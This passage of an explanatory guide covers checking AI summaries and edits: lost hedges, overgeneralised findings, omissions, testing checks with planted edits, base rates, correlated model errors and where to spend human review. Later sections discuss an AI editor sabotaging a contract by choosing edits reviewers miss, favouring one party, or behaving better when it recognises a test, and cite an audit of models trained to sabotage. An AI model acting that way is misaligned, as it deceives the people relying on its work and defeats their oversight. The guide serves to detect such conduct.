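Scores also depended on how much surrounding text was included. The method finds the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence and uses the best match. On the legal summaries, AlignScore averaged 0.36 with only the matching sentence, 0.52 with one neighbouring sentence on each side, and 0.64 with two. Experts wrote these summaries, so many of the low scores were probably false alarms that more context removed. Scores were also lower for general statements about a judgment or story than for specific ones. A general claim such as "The contractor carries most of the risk" depends on dozens of clauses, so a person should check claims like that.

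### Hedges that disappear

Summaries need a separate check for lost certainty markers, the words such as "possible" that show how certain a claim is. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested three models on summarising or simplifying 1,200 medical documents containing phrases such as "possible pneumonia". In summaries written for other clinicians, about half of the conditions disappeared. The summaries kept the original degree of certainty for only 43% to 46% of the conditions they did mention, and for about two in five they dropped the marker and stated the condition as definite. A program compared the wording using lists of words and phrases, so it may have counted some good rewordings as losses.

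BERTScore was about 82% in every condition, so it did not reveal the problem. Telling the models to preserve uncertain statements raised the share kept to between 56% and 63%, but the summaries still need checking. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a set of questions for checking certainty, such as whether the summary omits words like "may" or "suggests", and whether it turns a preliminary finding into an established fact.

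### Findings that get broader

Summaries of research can also stretch a finding to cover more people than the study did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of three things:

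- dropped the limits on whom it described ("parental warmth is protective")
- used the present tense instead of the past
- recommended an action

One trial found that a particular weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A Llama model's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, leaving out the dose, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period.

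Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one when the model was given a plain request, and when the request told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

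Asking for accuracy made results worse for every model in the table except Claude. A much more specific instruction, to keep uncertain statements uncertain, helped in the medical study by Du and colleagues. The two studies used different models and texts, but it seems sensible to name the qualifications a summary must keep and not just ask for accuracy.

For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These were not significantly more general than the articles, but the models' summaries had 4.85 times the experts' odds of containing a generalised conclusion. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports this as "five times more likely", which is an overstatement because odds are not probabilities. If 30% of the experts' summaries had such a conclusion, 4.85 times the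 odds would mean that 68% of the models' did, a little over twice the share. The comparison with experts also left out Claude, which had stayed closest to the abstracts.

Some of these changes matter much less than others. Peters and Chin-Yee count turning "was associated with" into "is associated with" as a generalisation, though few readers would act differently because of it. In the detailed counts for four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries always equals the number that moved from past to present tense, so tense may account for much of the result. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether the source had drawn the broader conclusions, not whether those conclusions were justified, which is the right standard for checking a summary.

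The models are from early 2025 or before, and the rates may be quite different now. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025), studies how laypeople, scientists and models interpret such general statements, and doesn't repeat the test. More recent evidence on overall quality is encouraging. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compares summaries of a medical consensus on knee injuries, and the models' summaries received generally high ratings. But a highly rated summary can still omit a dose or a time limit.

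Which part of a paper counts as the source also matters. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) raises the concern that authors may state a result more strongly in the abstract than in the discussion. A summary can match the abstract and still leave out doubts that the authors express in the discussion.

### Finding what is missing

Software has a harder time with omissions, because the summary contains nothing to look up. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, get around this by changing the source. They replace one fact in it, for example "nearly three quarters" with "nearly two thirds", and measure how much less probable the unchanged summary becomes in the eyes of a language model:

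> effect = ℓ(summary, given the original source) − ℓ(summary, given the altered source)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. Altering the fact in the source should make the summary less probable and the effect large if the summary mentions the fact, while the effect should be close to zero if the summary leaves it out. In the crane example, replacing "hoist brake" with "warning light" in the report should barely change ℓ, because the summary mentions neither.

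The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair included a chosen fact, often a qualification or a reason for a decision, and the other left it out. Given a random summary that included its fact and a random one that didn't, the best version ranked them correctly 82.5% of the time, compared with 64% for an entailment model. But harmless rewording of the source also changed the probabilities, and correcting for this reduced the 82.5% figure to around 60%. All the models were small, so asking a strong current model whether the summary mentions the brake might well work better.

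Someone still has to choose the facts, because most of the claims a program could extract from the source don't belong in a summary. Models also disagree on how many claims there are. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o found an average of 22 claims per article and a Gemma model found 14.

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh (2026) trained a program on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. The program learned which sentences from a patient's notes those clinicians tended to include, and it flags similar sentences that an AI summary leaves out. Two doctors reviewed summaries of 25 hospital stays without knowing which method had produced each flag. They confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary from OmitEHR and 3.3 from a method that relied on a language model throughout. Both figures are generous because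 an omission counted if either doctor confirmed it. The approach needs a large archive of good summaries, and it will probably miss whatever those clinicians habitually left out.

### When every sentence is true

A summary can mislead by what it selects and emphasizes, even when every sentence is true and no single omission is obvious. Suppose 40 tenants praise a new heating system and 12 report that it leaks. One summary could quote three tenants who praise it and mention "some teething problems" at the end. Another could open with the leaks. Both could pass a claim-by-claim check, but a landlord would draw opposite conclusions from them.

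A list of facts the summary should include, written before reading it, turns a vague complaint about slant into questions that can be answered, such as whether the summary says that 12 tenants reported leaks and whether it gives the number who were satisfied. The list should come first because, after reading a fluent summary, it is easy to believe that whatever it left out was unimportant. The AI that writes the summary shouldn't write the list, since it could leave the same things out of both.

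There is evidence that people disagree about what is important. In *Summarization of Narrative Clinical Data of Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, raters agreed less about thoroughness (0.41) than about accuracy (0.69), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports*, two people chose which model's summaries contained more of the important information. One most often picked GPT-4o mini, and the other most often picked Gemini 1.5 Pro.

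This is a good argument against a universal score for selection, but a much weaker one against a list for one document and one purpose. The raters were judging finished summaries on a general quality, whereas a landlord deciding whether to keep the heating system can say beforehand that leaks matter. If the landlord and the tenants' association want different lists, their disagreement is at least visible, and they can argue about it before either has seen the summary or ask for two summaries.

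A longer list also makes the summary longer, and if the list includes everything, readers are unlikely to finish the summary. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated AI summaries better than clinicians' summaries at avoiding important omissions. But only 40.5% agreed that the AI summaries were free of superfluous information, compared with 91.9% for the clinicians' summaries.

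A list can also miss facts that its writer didn't expect. Nobody would have listed the hoist brake before reading the inspection report. The person who writes the list should therefore read the source, or at least ask its author what they would most worry about a reader missing. Anyone who reads the source should read to the end, because *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that AI summaries resemble the beginning of a text slightly more than the middle or end, although the differences in similarity were only about 0.01 to 0.02.

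Emphasis is the hardest part to capture in a list, because a summary can include every listed fact and still mislead by the order it puts them in. A checker can test for this by giving the summary to someone who hasn't seen the source and asking what they would do. The summary needs rewriting if that person would keep the heating system but someone who read all 52 responses would call a plumber.

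## Measuring the check and interpreting what it flags

Someone checking an AI's edits sees the problems that the check caught, but not the ones it missed. Reading a random sample of the unflagged changes rarely helps, because harmful edits are uncommon. If one unflagged change in 10,000 is harmful, a careful reading of 300 has a 97% chance of finding none. Planting some known harmful edits and counting how many the check catches takes much less work.

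### Planting edits

1. Make test copies of real documents that the AI has edited.
2. Plant a few meaning-altering edits in each copy, covering every kind of edit across the whole set.
3. Add a similar number of harmless edits of about the same size.
4. Have a second person who knows the documents label each of these edits as harmful or harmless, without seeing the first person's labels. Drop any edit on which they disagree.
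5. Put the copies through the usual check, without telling the reviewers which documents are tests.
6. Record the catch rate and the false-alarm rate for each kind of edit.

Here are some suitable pairs for the building contract and its reports.

| Kind | Planted edit | Harmless edit of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | "must notify" → "should notify" | "must notify" → "must inform" |
| Quantity | "10 days" → "30 days" | "10 days" → "ten days" |
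| "And" and "or" | "late or unsafe" → "late and unsafe" | "late or unsafe" → "unsafe or late" |
| Strength of a claim | "suggests" → "proves" | "suggests" → "indicates" |
| Omission | "safe, except when wet" → "safe" | "each and every pipe" → "every pipe" |

Without the harmless edits, the results would be hard to interpret, as they were for LexFlip. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested a score used to decide whether to show people the answers a language model has found in a database. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. The score withheld 75% of the answers with one kind of error, a wrong aggregate, but it had also withheld 38% of the same answers before the error was planted.

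Results for each kind of edit are more useful than an overall rate, which can lead people to trust a check too much on some kinds and too little on others. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors of four types and three levels of severity in 30 recent scientific papers. They made three faulty copies of each paper, with at most four errors in each, and kept a clean copy to measure false alarms. One reviewer, an AI coding agent with detailed instructions, caught 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. It caught 91% of the numerical errors but only 27% of the citation errors.

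An unchanged copy of a contract is less useful for testing a check on edits, because its diff against the original is empty. This is another reason to plant harmless edits.

No list of error types is complete, a point *FLAWS* makes about tests that rely on a fixed set of them. It therefore targets a paper's main claims. Someone testing a check on contracts can similarly ask what the client most needs from the contract, then plant edits that take it away, whichever words those edits change.

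### Keeping reviewers unaware

Reviewers may do much better in a test than in their ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. Each went to one of 14 radiologists, who together missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours and missed an average of 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in routine screening, seven were found by all six radiologists.

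The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, which may have made a difference. Evans and colleagues think the main reason was that half the mammograms in that session showed cancer, compared with about 1% in the clinic. A laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* supports this explanation. People searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

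The size of the effect may differ, since looking for a tumour is quite different from reading a contract. But harmful edits, like tumours, are rare, so a test in which half the changes are harmful will probably make reviewers seem better at catching them than they are in practice. Planted edits should therefore make up only a small share of the changes reviewers see.

Reviewers can agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing when they will happen, as the radiologists did. The tester must also keep planted edits out of signed contracts. The hospital kept its test cases out of the official results, and told radiologists about a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report. For documents, the tester should keep test copies separate from the live files and run a diff against the original before anyone signs.

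Planting many edits all the time to keep reviewers alert can also increase false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tried this approach in a simulation of breast screening by adding fake targets. People found more of the targets, but in one experiment their false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and they became no better at telling targets from normal images. That would be too many false alarms for cancer screening, but it might be acceptable for a contract, where a false alarm takes a few minutes to check.

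### When the check misses nothing

Suppose the check catches all 60 planted edits. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because a check that misses one edit in 50 will often get through 60 without a miss. The usual approach is to find the highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect result 5% of the time:

> (1 − m)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

If the check misses none of the 60 edits, the *rule of three* estimates the 95% upper bound on its miss rate by dividing 3 by the number of trials, which gives 3/60, or 5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, credits the rule to the statistician Hanley's 1983 paper *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* If the check misses three of the 60 edits, the upper bound rises to about 12%.

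The bound is much weaker for each kind of edit taken separately. If the 60 edits are split evenly among ten kinds, catching all six of one kind is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 39% for that kind. (The rule of three would give 50%, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples above 30.) Lowering the bound to 5% for all ten kinds would take about 600 planted edits. A tester who can't manage that many could plant 60 changes to obligations, 60 to numbers and a few of each other kind.

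An upper bound is also a poor estimate of the true miss rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it to be cautious can lead to worse decisions later. Suppose one check missed none of 60 planted edits and a second missed 30 of 1,000. Their upper bounds are about 5% and 4%, so a cautious buyer would choose the second. But if every miss rate was equally likely beforehand, there is about an 84% chance that the first check's true miss rate is below 3%, the rate observed for the second.

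Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from what is already known instead of from an assumption meant to be neutral. For example, the best model in the FIND test missed about a quarter of the planted inconsistencies, so if a similar model catches 60 out of 60 planted edits, the first question is whether the edits were too easy.

### Planted edits and real ones

Planted edits can be much easier to catch than real ones. The score that Venkat and Anjali tested withheld between 70% and 100% of the answers with planted errors, depending on the kind of error, but only 44% of the answers the model really got wrong. It also withheld 36% of the correct answers, so it barely distinguished wrong answers from correct ones. Its designers had built the checks to catch a list of expected faults, and the researchers planted faults from that list. Many of the real errors came from misunderstanding the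 question, which is harder to detect than a reference to a table that doesn't exist.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap with image descriptions in *DetailVerifyBench*. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall, the share of wrong words it marked, was 0.66 for planted errors and 0.12 for errors that another Gemini model had made on its own. The gap appeared even though the researchers had removed any planted errors that a model could detect without seeing the image. One possible reason is that models tend to overlook the kinds of mistakes that models make. Still, the models that did well on planted errors mostly did well on real ones too, so a test with planted errors may be a good way to choose between two checks even when it overstates how much both catch.

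*HalluPeer* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A detector trained only on planted errors in peer reviews found all 20 genuine errors that people had identified in 1,161 real reviews. But it also flagged 22% of the reviews without such an error, or about 250 false alarms. With only 20 errors, even a perfect result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%.

Planted edits can also be harder to detect than real ones. Testers often plant single-word changes, while accidental damage is often much larger, such as a missing paragraph. A planted test is most likely to overestimate how many edits the check catches in cases of sabotage, because a capable model might choose edits that the reviewer is likely to miss.

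Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, divide tests for AI errors by whether the errors are natural, provoked from a model by researchers, or artificial. A good test of an editing check would use all three. Besides planting edits by hand, the tester can run the AI editor on a few hundred old documents and collect the changes of meaning it makes. Any harmful edit found later, especially one the check missed, should also go into the test set.

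### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose the AI makes 10,000 changes to a company's contracts in a year, and five of them are harmful. The check has a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. On average it flags 4.5 of the five harmful changes and 200 of the 9,995 harmless ones, or about 204 in total. Only about 2% of the flags point to a harmful change. In general, if a share h of the changes are harmful, the catch rate is c and the false-alarm rate is f, then

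> share of flags that are harmful = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

The table shows what happens when either rate improves.

| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Changes flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 204 | 2.2% |
| 100% | 2% | 205 | 2.4% |
| 90% | 1% | 104 | 4.3% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 14 | 31% |

Even a perfect catch rate barely raises the share of flags that are real changes of meaning, while a lower false-alarm rate raises it a lot. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about programs that look for hackers in a computer network, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Real intrusions are so rare that the false-alarm rate is what limits such a program's usefulness.

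A flag is still useful, because about one in 45 flagged changes is harmful, compared with one in 2,000 of all changes. At two minutes each, a person can review the 204 flagged changes in about seven hours, whereas reviewing all 10,000 changes would take more than 300. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every signal is expensive and ignoring them makes the detector useless, and looks for policies in between. For edits, a sensible policy is to give each flag a quick second look and take more serious action only if the reviewer confirms a change of meaning.

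Reviewers can also miss harmful edits that the check has flagged. A reviewer who has cleared 44 harmless flags in a row will expect the next one to be harmless too. If the check flags 90% of harmful edits and reviewers miss 30% of those, as people missed 30% of the rare targets in the laboratory, the whole procedure catches 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, of harmful edits.

### Adding a second check

If one check misses 30% of harmful edits and another misses 40%, and their errors are independent, both will miss 12% of them (0.3 × 0.4). If the second check misses everything the first one misses, the two together still miss 30%, so adding the second doesn't help. Gorbett and colleagues use these two cases as limits in their work on shared errors. They measured an average error correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family. At that correlation, these two checks would both miss about 20% of harmful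 edits.

They also measured what share of the more accurate model's errors a second model exposes by disagreeing with it. The average was about 40%, so the second model missed most of the errors.

Larger panels of models have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to decide whether one sentence entails another, which is also the basis of the two-way entailment test. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth from the number of models, k, and the average correlation between their errors, φ:

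> independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The right answer in this test was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore be reasonable minority opinions. But other studies also found that models tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten model judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

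Combining checks that work in different ways seems more promising than having several models read the same sentence. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested ways of finding wrong values in artificial data that imitates scientific literature. Comparing the values reported for the same material caught 58% of the errors, and 98% of its flags were right, but this method was useless for materials that appeared only once or twice. Adding other kinds of check raised the share of errors caught to 81% and lowered the share of correct flags to 85%. For a construction contract, a program that compares numbers and a person who knows the building site would probably miss different edits.

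To measure how much two checks overlap, the tester can run both on the same 60 planted edits and count the edits that both miss. If the first check misses 18 and the second misses 24, about seven shared misses would be expected from independent checks. Fifteen shared misses would mean that the second check adds very little.

A second check also adds false alarms. The table continues the example of 10,000 changes, assuming the two checks have false-alarm rates of 2% and 3% and make independent errors.

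| Rule | Harmful edits missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the better check | 30% | 200 |
| Review a change if either check flags it | 12% | 494 |
| Review a change only if both flag it | 58% | 6 |

Reviewing only the edits that both checks flag keeps the list short, but it misses more than half of the harmful edits, so it's rarely a good rule for an important document.

### Where to spend human review

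Once a company knows roughly how likely a change is to be harmful, it can decide whether a person should look at it. Let p be the probability that the change is harmful, r the share of harmful edits that the reviewer would catch, H the loss if a harmful edit gets through, and C the cost of the review. Reviewing the change prevents an expected loss of p × r × H, so it is worth doing when

> p × r × H > C, or p > C / (r × H)

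Suppose a review costs £2 of a reviewer's time and catches 80% of harmful edits. In the example above, about one in 45 flagged changes is harmful, compared with about one in 20,000 unflagged changes.

| Passage | Loss from a harmful edit | Review if the chance of harm is above | Flagged change | Unflagged change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report defects | £500,000 | 1 in 200,000 | Review | Review |
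| Replacement of lost keys | £500 | 1 in 200 | Review | Skip |
| History of the site | £20 | 1 in 8 | Skip | Skip |

So a person should read every change to the defects clause, even if the check didn't flag it. The probabilities are uncertain, but this hardly affects the decision, because the losses differ much more than the probabilities do. Even if unflagged changes were only a fifth as likely to be harmful as the company thinks, reviewing the defects clause would still be worthwhile.

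If there isn't time to review every change that passes the test, the reviewer should start with those that have the highest p × r × H / C. Ranking can greatly increase the share of errors among the items reviewed first. In one experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, a trained detector ranked statements that two models had both accepted. Depending on the dataset, 31% to 48% of the top-ranked tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of statements chosen at random.

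The rule has two weaknesses. It puts a price on everything, which is a bad way to treat clauses that protect people from injury, so a person should read all changes to those clauses. It also assumes that harmful edits are accidental. A saboteur might choose passages that nobody reads, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the changes the rule would skip.

### Reading a pattern

A single changed word can't separate error from intent, but many changes in the same direction might. Suppose an AI made 16 unrequested changes of meaning to the building contract, and 14 of them favour the contractor. If each change were equally likely to favour either party, the probability of 14 or more favouring the contractor would be

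> (120 + 16 + 1) / 2¹⁶ = 137 / 65,536 ≈ 0.2%

where 120, 16 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get exactly 14, 15 and 16.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks if the two directions are not equally likely. Most of the duties in a building contract fall on the contractor, so an AI that tends to soften duties will mostly help the contractor, even unintentionally. If 70% of its unintended changes favour the contractor, the probability of 14 or more rises to about 10%, which is unremarkable. The same issue arises in drug safety when several patients fall ill after taking a medicine. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends calculating how likely that number of cases would be by chance, given how common the illness is anyway.

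The probability that the AI is innocent also depends on how common sabotage is and what it would look like, so it is neither 0.2% nor 10%. Suppose again that one AI editor in a thousand is a saboteur, and that 90% of a saboteur's changes favour the party it wants to help. Exactly 14 out of 16 changes favouring the contractor would then be about 150 times as likely from a saboteur as from an editor with no lean, which would raise the probability of sabotage from 0.1% to about 13%. The same result would be less than four times as likely from a saboteur as from an innocent editor that favours the contractor in 70% of its changes, which would raise the probability only to about 0.4%.

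A pattern can also easily seem stronger than it is. If nine of the 14 changes that favour the contractor replace "must" with "should", they may reflect one habit rather than nine decisions. Counting them as one change leaves six of eight in the contractor's favour. If each change were equally likely to favour either party, the chance of six or more would be 14%. A company that examines 500 contracts with 16 changes each should also expect about one to have 14 or more changes in the contractor's favour by chance. Whoever decides which party each change favours should not know which party is under suspicion.

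The AI's ordinary drift is therefore the most important thing to find out, and there are several ways to measure it:

- Repeat the same edit in 20 or more new sessions. A lean that keeps coming back is more than a one-off accident, though it could still be a habit.
- Give the same document and instructions to other models. If they all favour the contractor, the cause is probably the document, the instructions or a habit that models share.
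- Edit similar documents in which the parties have changed places.

The most informative test is to swap the roles of two parties. If Ash Ltd is the contractor and Birch Ltd is the client, the tester makes a second version of the document in which Birch is the contractor and Ash is the client, and changes nothing else.

| Cause | Ash is the contractor | Birch is the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of softening duties | Changes mostly favour Ash | Changes mostly favour Birch |
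| A preference for Ash | Changes mostly favour Ash | Changes mostly favour Ash |

If the changes follow Ash into its new role, ordinary drift is a poor explanation. The model may have aims of its own, or it may be following instructions from the operator or an outsider, so the investigator should check the tool's instructions and logs before drawing a conclusion about the model. The test documents should look like ordinary work, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

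Developers can look for sabotage more directly. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a human auditor at Anthropic, working with an automated agent, correctly identified three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. However, Anthropic hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

### After confirming a harmful edit

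The response should begin before anyone knows the cause, because most of it is the same either way.

Before anyone corrects the document, somebody should save the edited version, the diff, the instructions from the user and the operator, the tool's logs, the model's name and version, and the reviewers' notes, because making corrections can destroy these records. The operator may also update the model soon, and then nobody will be able to repeat the edit under the same conditions.

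The next step is to restore the original wording from the saved copy, because asking the AI to undo its change risks another unrequested one. A new diff will confirm that the old words are back. Someone also has to look for text that people or the AI have since changed to match the altered clause, such as a site manual that now tells staff they "should" report defects.

Then the company should recheck earlier work by the same system, starting with the documents where a bad edit would do the most harm. Searching the old diffs for the same change is quick. The measured catch rate gives a rough estimate of how many bad edits remain. If the check catches 60% of them and has caught three, there were probably about five. The same check would probably miss the other two again, so the recheck needs a different method or a careful human reader. Until the recheck is finished, a person should approve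 each change before the system makes it to an important document.

Finally, the company has to tell everyone who relied on the altered text, including the other party if the contract is already signed. The message should give the old wording, the new wording and the dates when the wrong version was in use. It should also say that an AI changed the clause, and mention sabotage only if there is evidence for it. If the parties have signed the altered version, they will also need a lawyer, because correcting the file doesn't by itself change what they agreed to. The client should ask the contractor straight away whether it has suspected any defects since the signing, because it may not have reported them under the altered clause.
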